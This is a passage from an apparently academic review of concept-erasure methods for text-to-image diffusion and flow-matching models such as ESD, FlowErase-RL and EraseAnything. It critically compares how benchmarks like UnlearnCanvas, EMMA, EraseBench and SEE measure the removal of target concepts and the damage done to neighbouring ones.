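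Some recent work avoids lists of concepts. *AEGIS* (2026), for example, uses no retention data and limits each update's effect on other concepts by adjusting the update's direction.

### Flow-matching models

Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux learn by flow matching, so an erasure loss has to target a velocity instead of a noise prediction. Training mixes an image $x$ with noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)\epsilon + tx$, so $t = 0$ is pure noise and $t = 1$ is the image. The velocity is $v = x - \epsilon$.

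The reason Kumar and colleagues gave for calling ESD incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 is that ESD relies on a fixed noise schedule, while the newer model's schedule adapts to its input. They didn't test this on version 3, and the argument isn't convincing. Rearranging the two formulas above gives $v = (x_t - \epsilon)/t$, so any noise prediction can be converted into a velocity. Converting ESD's target this way gives

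$$v_{\text{target}} = v_\varnothing - \eta\left[v_c - v_\varnothing\right]$$

which is the same formula with velocities in place of noise. Both predictions come from the same noisy image at the same $t$. A different schedule changes how often training visits each noise level, but the subtraction still works. The incompatibility is with ESD's original code.

The choice of layers is a more serious difference. These models process text and image together in joint attention layers, so they have no separate cross-attention layers for ESD-x to train. EraseAnything, the earlier adaptation of ESD's loss to Flux, trains small add-on matrices in the parts of the attention layers that handle text. It also penalises attention to the target's words, so it is not a behaviour-only method. Its successor, *EraseAnything++* (2026), extends the approach to video and, like EraseDiff, treats erasure and retention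 as two objectives to balance.

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) replaces the prediction target with a reward for finished images. The model generates eight images at a time, a scoring function rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For an erased object or style, the score is the image's CLIP similarity to the prompt with that object or style removed. For nudity, the score also includes a detector's output. Some batches instead use prompts from a retain set and reward images that match both the prompt and a stored reference image. The share of these batches rises when erasure is going well and falls when it isn't.

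The paper compares this method with ESD on FLUX.1 Schnell. It describes ESD only in terms of a U-Net and noise predictions, and doesn't explain how ESD was adapted to Flux or which layers were trained. The table gives the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet found in images generated from the I2P prompts. For the ten Imagenette objects, it gives the percentage of the original classification accuracy that remained.

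| Model | Exposed body parts | Erased object | Other nine objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Flux | 602 | 100 | 100 |
| ESD | 419 | 54.8 | 55.4 |
| EraseAnything | 360 | 79.0 | 71.7 |
| FlowErase-RL | 53 | 0.8 | 98.1 |

On Flux, ESD removed 30% of the detected nudity, compared with 83% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. When erasing an object, it harmed the other nine as much as the target. In the original experiment, the same calculation gives 16% for the erased object and 81% for the others. Either ESD's approach works poorly on Flux or this version was badly adapted or tuned, and it is impossible to tell which without the missing details.

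FlowErase-RL's object-erasure results are impressive, and they were measured with a classifier that was not used in training. Its CLIP scores deserve less weight because the method rewards CLIP similarity directly and its retain set includes COCO prompts. After nudity erasure, the CLIP score on COCO captions rose from 31.3 to 32.6, above the original model's.

In a test on "gas pump", the retention reward, which was meant to protect other concepts, unexpectedly helped mainly to remove the target. The model kept 88.8% of its accuracy on gas pumps without the reward and none with it, while accuracy on the other objects was about 98% either way. The reward also did not prevent damage in an older model. When *FlowErase-RL* applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.4, the number of nude body parts detected fell from 743 to 29, but FID worsened from 34.9 to 56.4.

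## How retention is measured and what each measure misses

A retention score depends on which prompts researchers test and how they judge the images. Many papers generate images from COCO captions and report FID and CLIP score. These aggregate scores can show that a model has broken down overall, but they barely change when it loses only a few concepts. Newer benchmarks check whether each image shows what its prompt named, which reveals much more damage, although the checks are sometimes wrong.

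### Why scores on general captions stay flat

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, and 20 of them involve neighbouring concepts. If erasure lowers accuracy on those 20 from 85% to 66% and leaves the other 980 unchanged, the overall average falls by $0.02 \times 19 = 0.38$ percentage points. That looks like noise, even though the model has lost more than a fifth of its correct images of neighbouring concepts. COCO captions may dilute the loss further, because most COCO concepts are only weakly related to the erased one, as *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out.

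CLIP score also changes little when a concept disappears. *SPEED* (2025) reports that erasing Snoopy with Concept Ablation lowered Snoopy's CLIP score only from 28.51 to 25.44. If 2% of the prompts in a general test each lost that much, the average would fall by 0.06. Mickey Mouse's score barely changed (26.62 to 26.63), although the FID between Mickey images from the models before and after erasure was 37. The images had clearly changed, but neither number shows whether they had become worse.

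FID can even improve when images get worse. Part of it is the squared distance between the average features of the generated images and those of the reference photographs. Let $m$ be the difference between those averages before the erasure. If 2% of the generated images change, and their average features move by $d$, this part of FID becomes

$$\|m + 0.02\,d\|^2 = \|m\|^2 + 0.04\,m\cdot d + 0.0004\,\|d\|^2$$

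The last term is tiny unless $d$ is huge. The middle term is negative when the changed images move towards the average reference photograph. A model that generates an ordinary street scene when prompted for a rare animal could therefore get a better FID than one that generates the animal.

FID also depends heavily on the number of images. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), which introduces an erasure method for flow-matching models, reports an FID of 115.3 for the unedited model with 480 COCO captions and 21.3 with 10,000. After the method erased nudity, FID fell to 109.0 with 480 captions, an apparent improvement, but rose slightly to 21.7 with 10,000. FID values are therefore not comparable between papers that used different numbers of images.

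Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, tested whether such scores distinguish between methods. They compared 11 methods using CLIP score and CMMD, an alternative to FID that uses CLIP's image features. After object erasures, ten of the methods kept at least 96% of the original model's CLIP score on COCO captions. ESD kept 99%, and its CMMD was almost unchanged. The exception was SDD, which kept only 37%, so general scores can reveal when a model has broken down. Kim and colleagues had found SDD's FID only slightly worse than ESD-x's, so Fuchi and Takagi's reimplementation of SDD may have been faulty.

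Researchers still rely on FID and CLIP score. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for comparing 12 erasure methods, which includes both scores, computed on COCO, among its standard measures of image quality. The library also has separate retention measures, one of which uses prompts that the user supplies.

### How UnlearnCanvas works

UnlearnCanvas, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, scores retention concept by concept. Its design addresses a practical problem, which is that classifiers often fail to recognise artists' styles in generated images. When the researchers trained a classifier on WikiArt, a collection of real paintings, it identified the style of 85% of unseen paintings but only 41% of images from a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model trained on the same collection. They therefore built a dataset with more uniform styles:

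1. Collect 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object, such as dogs, towers and sandwiches.
2. Use a commercial photo editor to convert every photograph into 60 styles. This gives 24,000 images, each labelled with an object and a style.
3. Fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these images with prompts of the form "An image of dogs in Van Gogh style".
4. Train classifiers to recognise the styles and objects. The style classifier is correct on 98.8% of the fine-tuned model's images.
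5. Erase one style or object from the fine-tuned model, generate images from prompts for the target and for everything else, and classify them. Repeat this for 50 of the styles and all 20 objects.

Unlearning accuracy is the share of images from target prompts that the classifier does not recognise as the target. The two retention scores are computed on images from the other prompts. If the target is Van Gogh's style, in-domain retain accuracy is the share of these images in which the classifier recognises the requested style, and cross-domain retain accuracy is the share in which it recognises the requested object. If the target is dogs, in-domain accuracy measures how often it recognises the other objects, and cross-domain accuracy measures how often it recognises the styles.

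The table gives the 2024 results for ESD and three of the later methods, in percent.

| Method | Erased | Unlearning accuracy | In-domain retention | Cross-domain retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Style | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 |
| ESD | Object | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| Concept Ablation | Style | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Concept Ablation | Object | 46.7 | 90.1 | 82.0 |
| SalUn | Style | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 |
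| SalUn | Object | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| EraseDiff | Style | 92.4 | 73.9 | 98.9 |
| EraseDiff | Object | 86.7 | 94.0 | 48.5 |

ESD removed the most but also did the most damage when it erased objects. Concept Ablation's high retention is less impressive because it left more than half of the target objects recognisable.

The benchmark also reports one FID per method, averaged over style and object erasures. ESD scored 65.6 and SalUn scored 61.1. This small gap does not reflect how much the methods differed in retention, since SalUn kept almost every style after erasing an object while ESD lost more than half.

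### Why erasing objects did more harm

ESD's target has no replacement concept, which probably matters more for an object than for a style. Steering away from a style can change colour and texture but leave shapes intact, which fits the 94% of objects that survived. Steering away from an object disrupts the shapes. When Zhang and colleagues prompted ESD models for erased objects, the images mostly had no identifiable object and looked like waves or foliage, and the classifier usually labelled them "Sea" or "Trees". SalUn, which substitutes another label, produced images that still contained some kind of object and kept more of the requested style.

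Those images came from prompts for the erased objects, so they don't directly explain the damage to other prompts. But the loss of structure could easily have spread, because all prompts share the cross-attention weights that ESD changed, and the benchmark's prompts differ only in their words for the object and style.

Two features of the experiment may also have made ESD look worse. Zhang and colleagues used ESD-x for both kinds of target, whereas Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase objects. Zhang and colleagues also tuned SalUn's settings with a grid search but kept ESD's published settings, which were designed for ordinary Stable Diffusion. Tuning ESD too might have narrowed the gap.

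The benchmark's results for all nine methods don't support a general rule that erasing objects does more harm. In-domain retention was lower after object erasures for four methods and higher for five. Cross-domain retention was lower for six and higher for three. SalUn had higher retention after object erasures on both measures.

### Is cross-domain retention harder?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that cross-domain retention is harder than in-domain retention. Their table covers nine methods and two kinds of target, and the claim holds in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The exceptions are ESD, EraseDiff and SalUn when erasing styles, and SalUn when erasing objects.

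A different rule fits ESD and EraseDiff better, because both damaged styles more than objects whether they were erasing a style or an object. After style erasures, ESD models produced the right style 81% of the time and the right object 94% of the time. After object erasures, the figures were 44% for styles and 56% for objects. EraseDiff shows the same pattern more strongly. SalUn did more damage within the target's own domain in both cases, the opposite of the original claim. The claim therefore describes the other six methods fairly well, but doesn't hold for erasure in general.

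The comparison also gives little information about neighbouring concepts. In-domain retention after erasing Van Gogh's style is an average over styles as different as Monet, Mosaic and Neon Lines, so a method could ruin the model's ability to produce Monet's style and still score well.

### Retention scores for Selective Amnesia

Zhang and colleagues left Selective Amnesia out of UnlearnCanvas because it needed too much computation. Based on the running times reported by Heng and Soh and by Moon and colleagues, testing it on all 70 targets would have taken from about 5,600 to more than 33,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 60,000 for the whole study. Reusing work that doesn't depend on the target, such as the Fisher calculation, would lower these totals. Most later comparisons also omit the method, including those by Fuchi and Takagi and by Mansi and colleagues.

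The main exception is the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, in which Moon and colleagues found heavy damage from Selective Amnesia. It uses 16,000 prompts per target. The table compares Selective Amnesia with other methods on nearby dictionary words, other objects in the prompt and FID, and also shows how often the target still appeared. The percentages are averages over the kinds of target.

| Model | Target still present | Nearby words | Other objects in the prompt | FID |
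|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.9% | 59.2% | 56.4% | 13.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 30.1% | 52.8% | 60.1% | 13.6 |
| UCE | 25.0% | 53.5% | 57.7% | 13.8 |
| ESD | 14.3% | 26.0% | 54.8% | 14.2 |
| Selective Amnesia | 17.3% | 13.1% | 50.8% | 26.5 |

FID correctly ranks Selective Amnesia as the most damaged model, but it puts ESD only 0.4 points behind UCE, although UCE kept twice as many of the nearby words. UCE also left more of the targets in place. ImageReward, a model trained to predict which images people prefer for a given prompt, separated the two more clearly on the same COCO captions. The original model scored 0.17, UCE 0.19, ESD −0.08 and Selective Amnesia −0.32. General captions can therefore reveal more damage when the score reflects how well each image fits its prompt.

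Erasing a concept can affect nearby words that a person might not think to test. After ESD erased Pikachu, the yellow cartoon character, the prompt "banana" produced a banana in two images out of ten, down from eight, and "lemon" produced a lemon in three, down from nine. Selective Amnesia affected both words similarly and also reduced "yellow bird" from ten to two. Ten images per word are too few for precise comparisons, but the pattern suggests that the erasures affected things that share Pikachu's colour.

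These percentages depend on an imperfect judge. For most concepts without a specialised classifier, Moon and colleagues show a vision-language model three reference images and ask whether a new image contains the same concept. In tests on cartoon characters and art styles, its answers were correct about 83% of the time. These errors probably explain part of the original model's low score on nearby words, but a difference as large as the one between ESD and UCE is harder to attribute to them.

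### What a classifier cannot see

A classifier may still recognise a dog that is smeared and has five legs, so its accuracy does not show that the pictures are good. Moon and colleagues added an aesthetic score for images from prompts that name the target, but among the models in the table above it ranged only from 5.10 for Selective Amnesia to 5.34 for the original model. The score also does not depend on the prompt, so an attractive picture of the wrong thing can score well.

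Classifier accuracy also misses a loss of variety. If an edited model draws the same brown dog every time, its accuracy on "dog" is still 100%. Recall, which Heng and Soh measured on their small models, can detect this loss, but most benchmarks of text-to-image erasure don't include it. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) similarly argues that UnlearnCanvas's classifier can't compare whole distributions of images.

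Prompts that name only an object and a style also can't test whether the model follows detailed instructions. To test this, Moon and colleagues use a language model to list the objects in a prompt other than the erased target, and a vision-language model to check the generated image for each one. The results need careful interpretation, because these objects appeared more often after Concept Ablation than in the original model's images. Moon and colleagues suggest that the original model also has to fit the target into the scene, which makes the other objects harder to draw.

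Fuchi and Takagi have GPT-4o describe the original and edited models' images for the same prompt, then measure how similar the descriptions are. The score is zero if the target is still there, so a low average can mean that removal failed or that the rest of the prompt was lost. ESD scored 0.95 for styles but only 0.49 for objects. Failed erasures explain the low object score better than loss of the rest of the prompt does. Many methods did badly on cats, dogs and frogs, which made up half of the object targets, but had little trouble with the other three. If three targets scored about 0.97 and three scored zero, the average would be about 0.49.

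Even detecting whether a concept is present can be hard. *TILDE* (2026) notes that classifiers trained on natural photographs can fail on generated images in which a person would easily recognise the concept, and that these classifiers limit experiments to the concepts they were trained to recognise. It instead uses a vision-language model, together with a CLIP score for the harmless part of the prompt. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) shows that images with similar classifier scores can differ in how clearly a person sees the erased concept. When a classifier misses a concept, the erasure method looks better at removal and worse at retention than it is.

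### What EMMA adds

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, tests 206 targets: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 logos and seven kinds of unsafe content. For each target, it measures retention separately on randomly chosen concepts and on the five concepts ChatGPT named as most similar. For unsafe content, the random concepts are objects and the similar ones are harmless things that resemble the target. ESD was applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each cell below gives the original model's score followed by ESD's. The first three columns are percentages.

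| Kind of target | Target absent when named | Random concepts kept | Similar concepts kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 5.7 → 89.7 | 94.4 → 87.8 | 94.5 → 74.6 | 42.9 → 34.8 |
| Celebrities | 10.3 → 96.8 | 78.7 → 78.1 | 82.2 → 68.6 | 130.0 → 84.2 |
| Art styles | 32.2 → 98.3 | 67.5 → 31.3 | 68.7 → 20.0 | 111.1 → 86.4 |
| Unsafe content | 47.1 → 80.5 | 95.1 → 92.2 | 63.1 → 48.0 | 77.0 → 69.7 |
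| Logos | 57.3 → 90.1 | 43.5 → 31.1 | 39.2 → 27.1 | 97.0 → 75.9 |

For every kind of target, FID improved while retention of similar concepts fell. Wei and colleagues compute FID by comparing images from their test prompts with COCO photographs. Most of these prompts name a single thing, so the original model's images may look less like COCO's everyday scenes than an edited model's failed images do. Whatever the cause, Wei and colleagues were wrong to conclude from these scores that most methods preserve image quality.

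The table also shows the opposite of the UnlearnCanvas result for ESD, with style erasure damaging other styles far more than object erasure damaged other objects. One likely reason is the choice of styles. EMMA's styles are all named artists, many from the same movements, while those in UnlearnCanvas are mostly uniform photo effects. The models also differ, since Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on a small set of styles and objects. How much harm an erasure does therefore depends on which styles and objects are in the test.

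EMMA also includes prompts that describe the target without naming it. ESD kept erased objects out of 89.7% of images when the prompt named them, but out of 61.7% when the prompt described them at length. The original model failed to draw the object from 23.2% of these descriptions, so some of ESD's apparent successes would have occurred without erasure.

The benchmark also measures social bias by checking whether images of "a person" look more like the model's images of men than of women, and more like its images of White people than of Black or Asian people. When CLIP was used to compare images, the gender score rose after ESD from 0.005 to between 0.007 and 0.014, depending on the kind of target, but the ethnicity scores fell or stayed the same. When a measure of structural similarity was used instead, the gender score hardly changed. These results only partly support Wei and colleagues'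 claim that ESD consistently amplifies both gender and ethnic bias.

The object results depend on the classifier ML-Decoder, which Wei and colleagues chose from three options. They labelled the objects in a sample of images by hand and measured how closely each classifier's list matched theirs, with 1 as a perfect match. According to the supplement to *EMMA*, ML-Decoder scored 0.97 on images from the original model and 0.70 on images from ESD models. CLIP fell from 0.97 to 0.52. A vision-language model that wrote captions fell from 1.00 to 0.40, perhaps partly because captions can leave out objects. The comparison exaggerates the drop, because the original model's images came only from prompts that named the object, while the edited models also received indirect descriptions. Still, classifiers that are almost perfect on ordinary generated images can be much less reliable on images from edited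 models.

EMMA's most useful addition is measuring random and similar concepts separately. ESD lost 7 points on random objects and 20 on similar ones. For celebrities, it lost less than 1 point on random people and 14 on similar ones. The two losses were about equal only for logos. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* found a similar gap using five targets (four animals and a castle). ESD kept 80.6% of the original model's accuracy on neighbouring concepts and 97.0% on unrelated ones.

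More researchers now report the two separately, as *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) does, but they haven't agreed on how to choose the similar concepts. Moon and colleagues use distance in CLIP's text space, and Wei and colleagues ask ChatGPT. Two benchmarks, EraseBench (from *Erasing More Than Intended?*, 2025) and SEE, define them by specific relationships, such as that between a category and its members. In *I-CARE*, Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) still call the evaluation of damage to related concepts inconsistent.

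## Damage to neighbouring concepts

Benchmarks that score related and unrelated concepts separately show that ESD mostly damages the related ones. The ESD loss involves only the target prompt, so this damage must come from weights that several prompts share. A short calculation shows which other prompts a training step should affect, and by how much.

### How a training step on one prompt changes another

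Let $c_f$ be the target prompt, and let

$$r = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_f,t) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}$$

be the gap between the model's current prediction and ESD's training target. ESD minimises $\|r\|^2$. Let $J_f$ be the matrix of slopes that gives the change in each entry of the prediction for a small change in each weight. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\mu$ then changes the weights by

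$$\Delta\theta = -2\mu\,J_f^\top r$$

Now take another prompt $c_n$, such as "donkey" when the target is "horse", with its own noisy image $x'_t$ and its own slopes $J_n$. Over a small enough step, the prediction is nearly a straight-line function of the weights. The first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\epsilon_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(x'_t,c_n,t) - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t,c_n,t) \approx J_n\,\Delta\theta = -2\mu\left(J_nJ_f^\top\right)r$$

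Each entry of $J_nJ_f^\top$ is the dot product of two gradients, one from the donkey prediction and one from the horse prediction. The donkey prediction therefore shifts in proportion to the overlap between these gradients.

If each prediction were a single number, with gradient $g_f$ for "horse" and $g_n$ for "donkey", a gradient step on the horse prediction would change the donkey prediction by $g_n\cdot g_f/\|g_f\|^2$ times as much. Suppose the model has two weights and the gradients are $(2, 1)$ for "horse", $(1.5, 1)$ for "donkey" and $(-0.5, 1)$ for "castle". The ratio is $4/5 = 0.8$ for "donkey" and zero for "castle", so a step that lowers the horse prediction by 0.1 also lowers the donkey prediction by 0.08 but does not change the castle prediction. The castle prediction depends on both weights too, so damage requires gradients that point in similar directions as well as shared weights.

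### What this predicts about similar concepts

For the cross-attention layers that ESD-x trains, we can work out part of the overlap exactly. Such a layer multiplies each word's text vector $\tau$ by a matrix $W_V$. If $\delta$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the result for the target word, a gradient step changes the matrix by $-\mu\,\delta\,\tau_f^\top$. The result for any other word then changes by

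$$-\mu\,\delta\,(\tau_f\cdot\tau_n)$$

The layer pushes "donkey" in the same direction as "horse", by an amount that depends on how similar their text vectors are. Prompts that share a word should affect each other strongly. All prompts should affect each other at least slightly, because they open with the same marker, and CLIP's text encoder always produces the same vector for it.

The layers that ESD-u trains receive image features instead of words, so another concept's overlap with the target depends more on how similar their noisy images look. ESD-u should therefore also degrade images of things that resemble the target or usually appear beside it, even if their names are unrelated.

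The damage also depends on the size of $r$. At the start of training, the edited model is identical to the original, so $r$ is $(1+\eta)$ times the concept's contribution to the prediction. This helps explain why a larger $\eta$ did more damage in ESD's original object test.

The approximation holds for one small step, but ESD takes 1,000. The gradients change as the weights move, and the terms the expansion leaves out grow with the square of the distance moved. ESD also uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight so that weights with small gradients move almost as far as weights with large ones. The relevant overlap is therefore a reweighted version of the one above.

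A shifted prediction also doesn't always damage the picture. It may only rearrange the scene, or it may turn a donkey into something else. The sampler combines dozens of predictions, and guidance multiplies the differences between them.

### Look-alikes and shared settings

*Beyond Text Prompts* provides evidence that visual resemblance affects which neighbouring concepts are damaged. It erased "gun" and "tench", a freshwater fish, then scored how well each model could still produce things similar to the target in shape or setting. The table also includes Co-Erasing, a method that adds pictures of the target to the training.

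| Erased | Concept checked | Original | ESD | Co-Erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | Phone | 98.0% | 79.6% | 53.1% |
| Gun | Camera | 92.5% | 68.3% | 39.7% |
| Gun | Umbrella | 96.3% | 92.6% | 55.6% |
| Tench | Goldfish | 98.2% | 75.9% | 48.2% |
| Tench | Whale | 97.8% | 75.6% | 60.0% |
| Tench | Dolphin | 100% | 94.5% | 87.3% |

A camera can be a neighbour of a gun because both are dark, hand-held objects that people point at things. Erasing the tench harmed pictures of whales as much as pictures of goldfish, although whales are not fish. Co-Erasing did more damage than ESD in all six cases, as we would expect if training on pictures spreads the erasure to things that look alike. However, the two methods also differ in other ways that might explain this result. Each percentage seems to come from only about 50 images, so the small differences are weak evidence.

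### Overlap inside the network

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* measured an overlap score that is related to gradient overlap. For each concept, it ran the original model on 50 prompts and recorded the output of a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network. The score is the share of the target concept's recordings that are close to at least one recording of a neighbouring concept. Two recordings count as close if they are within the typical distance between two of the target's recordings.

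The table compares this score with the results of ESD. The two "kept" columns give accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. The last column shows how much erasure changed the network's internal activity at a later layer on prompts for neighbouring concepts.

| Target | Overlap | Target removed | Neighbours kept | Unrelated kept | Internal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 88.0% | 83.0% | 99.0% | 128 |
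| Cat | 0.77 | 66.0% | 87.4% | 98.0% | 195 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 80.0% | 81.1% | 97.0% | 214 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 94.5% | 58.0% | 95.0% | 221 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 75.0% | 93.5% | 96.0% | 235 |

The internal shift rises with overlap in every row, as the calculation would suggest, but the damage to images does not. Erasing dogs, which had the greatest overlap, damaged neighbouring concepts the least. The most damage came from erasing bears, which were also the most thoroughly erased target.

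The choice of neighbours explains part of this. The five neighbours of "dog" are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs. A model that still draws 93.5% of them has failed to erase dogs rather than preserved neighbouring concepts. The neighbours of "horse" similarly include mares, stallions and foals.

Other models gave clearer results. On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, ESD kept 90.9% of neighbouring concepts when erasing "cat", 85.0% when erasing "castle" and 77.1% when erasing "dog". Their overlap scores of 0.65, 0.72 and 0.92 predict this order. The overlap for "castle" was 0.27 in the older model, so overlap depends on the model as well as the concept.

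On FLUX, ESD kept only 36% to 41% of neighbouring concepts for the same three targets, but at least 95% of unrelated concepts. FLUX uses a different text encoder, T5, and the overlap measure found no overlap in it for any target tested. Similar text vectors therefore can't fully explain the damage to neighbours, and some of the overlap must arise in the image network.

### Is the damage unavoidable?

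"You Can't Have It Both Ways" goes further and presents a proof that thorough erasure must disturb other concepts. Let $\kappa$ be the true overlap, $\varepsilon$ the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target, and $L$ a limit on how fast that probability can change as the internal activity moves. The average shift $\gamma$ on prompts for other concepts then satisfies

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

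The argument is that removing the target requires moving the network's activity by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$, and that some prompts for other concepts produce activity in the same region, so their activity must move too.

The second step assumes that the share of other concepts' prompts in the shared region is at least $\kappa$, although $\kappa$ measures a share of the target's region. This assumption is hard to accept. Only seven of the 65 concepts in the paper's vocabulary count as neighbours of "horse", and the paper calls the overlap with non-neighbours negligible. If so, at most about 11% of the other concepts' prompts can fall in the shared region, far below the 81% that the proof needs.

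The first step is also uncertain, because it compares the original model with the edited one, while the paper checked the limit $L$ only by varying prompts within the original model. Even if the bound holds, it applies to internal activity, which can change without ruining an image. The experiments show that damage tends to concentrate near the target, but whether a better method could avoid most of it is still unknown.

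### EraseBench

EraseBench, the benchmark that *Erasing More Than Intended?* presented at the ICCV conference in October 2025, tests four kinds of relation between a target and the concepts that should survive. Researchers from Google, McGill University and Rice University built it from more than 100 concepts:

- **Similar objects.** After "cat" is erased, the model should still draw tigers, cheetahs, lynxes and panthers.
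- **Similar artists.** Erasing Van Gogh should leave Paul Cézanne and Émile Bernard.
- **Subset and superset.** Erasing "goldfish" should leave guppies and clownfish. Most of these examples are really siblings within a category, not a category and its members.
- **Paired words.** Erasing "lock" should leave "key", and erasing "sun" should leave "moon".

The team used language models, the ImageNet hierarchy and the WikiArt collection to find candidate concepts, then discarded those that image generators drew poorly. A language model wrote at least ten prompts for each concept, from "a tiger" to full scene descriptions. Each edited model generated ten images per prompt, and CLIP assigned each image the best-matching label.

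The next table gives the percentage of images of related concepts that CLIP labelled correctly. It includes AdvUnlearn and Receler. Receler adds small "eraser" layers after the cross-attention layers. Like AdvUnlearn, it trains against adversarial prompts, but it is also designed to limit its changes to the part of the image where the target would appear.

| Model | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired words |
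|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| ESD | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| Receler | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |

ESD lost 19 points on similar objects, 29 on similar artists and 18 on paired words. It also removed the targets less completely than the other two methods. CLIP still recognised the erased object in 24.5% of ESD's images, compared with 8.1% for Receler and 8.7% for AdvUnlearn. In the subset and superset group, accuracy on related concepts fell from 92.1% to 60.1% with AdvUnlearn and to 36.7% with Receler.

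Wei and colleagues found that CLIP makes more mistakes on images from edited models, so some of the apparent losses may be labelling errors. The results for unrelated concepts suggest that such errors aren't the main cause. After erasing "cat", "goat" or "seal", all the methods still produced a recognisable house or hot-air balloon every time. However, these were the only two unrelated concepts, and both are easy to recognise.

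### Individual concepts in EraseBench

The averages combine very different outcomes. After ESD erased "cat", accuracy fell from 100% to 94% on "tiger", from 94% to 75% on "lynx" and from 84% to 42% on "panther". A lynx looks at least as much like a house cat as a panther does, so visual resemblance alone doesn't predict which concept loses the most accuracy. Receler did far more damage to these three concepts, leaving "tiger" at 27%, "panther" at 15% and "lynx" at 12%, even though its average for similar objects is almost the same as ESD's.

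Erasing "goldfish" shows the same contrast. "Clownfish" fell from 100% to 97% after ESD and 95% after AdvUnlearn, but to 19% after Receler. Erasing "ukulele" damaged "acoustic guitar" with all three methods, lowering it from 96% to 43% with ESD, 33% with AdvUnlearn and 21% with Receler.

In one case ESD damaged neighbouring concepts without removing the target. When it was used to erase "seal", accuracy on "seal" rose from 53% to 68%, while "sea lion" fell from 94% to 62% and "walrus" from 77% to 52%. CLIP may have confused different kinds of seal, which would make the figure for the target unreliable, but that wouldn't easily explain the drop for "walrus".

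Erasing a concept with ESD can also damage a concept commonly paired with it, even when the two look different. After ESD erased "lock", accuracy on "key" fell from 98% to 59%. This may be because many of the generated locks that ESD trains on come with keys, so steering the model away from those pictures also steers it away from keys. Accuracy fell less for "moon" after erasing "sun" (73% to 62%) and for "saucer" after erasing "cup" (87% to 79%).

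### Picture quality

After erasure, a neighbouring concept can still be recognisable but look worse. To measure this, *Erasing More Than Intended?* uses Rich Automatic Human Feedback (RAHF), a model trained on people's ratings of generated images. RAHF gives one score for freedom from artefacts, such as misplaced limbs, and another for aesthetic appeal. Higher scores are better. The paper reports these scores for AdvUnlearn and two other methods, but not for ESD or Receler.

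| Erased concept | Artefact score: original | Artefact score: AdvUnlearn | Aesthetic score: original | Aesthetic score: AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 87.7 | 74.6 | 80.9 | 72.3 |
| Goat | 83.2 | 69.8 | 78.4 | 70.1 |
| Lock | 85.2 | 66.2 | 76.7 | 76.8 |
| Goldfish | 84.2 | 71.9 | 78.2 | 72.5 |

Erasing "lock" caused the largest fall in the artefact score but left the aesthetic score unchanged. Nine participants also compared images of related concepts from the original model and from AdvUnlearn, and most preferred the original model's images for quality, lack of distortion and fit with the prompt.

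A further test used Gecko, which generates questions about the prompt and answers them from the image. On prompts for concepts that should have survived, the share of correct answers fell from 77.6% to 68.6% after AdvUnlearn. For visually similar objects, the share of correct answers to questions about whether an object was present fell less, from 89.0% to 83.1%. The test covered only four erased concepts, but it suggests that many images from the edited models still contain the right object, with other details wrong.

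### SEE and the spread of attributes

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) builds the SEE benchmark from 79 everyday objects. Each prompt names an object either alone or with any combination of a size, a colour and a material, as in "a small red wooden car". With three options for each attribute, that gives 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total, with four images per prompt.

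Saha and colleagues tested how often edited models could still produce concepts other than the erased one. When scored with CLIP, the original model succeeded 92.2% of the time, compared with 53.9% for ESD and 54.9% for AdvUnlearn. Scoring with three vision-language models gave similar results. The damage was greater for concepts whose text was closer to the target's, and for prompts that differed from the target in fewer attributes.

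Erasing a concept seems more likely to damage others that share a word with it, as the calculation for cross-attention predicts. In the sample images, models with "blue couch" erased could no longer draw a blue chair, and models with "green broccoli" erased could no longer draw a green handbag. But erasing "large bed" also damaged "red clock", which shares no descriptive word with it.

A loss of 38 points over all other objects is surprisingly large, given that ESD did far less damage to random objects in EMMA and to unrelated concepts in "You Can't Have It Both Ways". SEE's prompts repeat the same nine attributes for every object, which might spread the damage more widely. SEE also states that it leaves out fine-tuning methods, although ESD and AdvUnlearn are both fine-tuning methods. Its ESD figures need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

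SEE also measures attribute leakage, in which a property meant for one object appears on another. Saha and colleagues used prompts such as "a wooden bench and a bird", which give an attribute to the target and none to a second object. In the original model, the second object had the attribute 35.0% of the time. After ESD this rose to 60.9%, and after AdvUnlearn to 60.0%. One model that had erased "bench" produced a wooden bird. Sizes leaked more than colours or materials.

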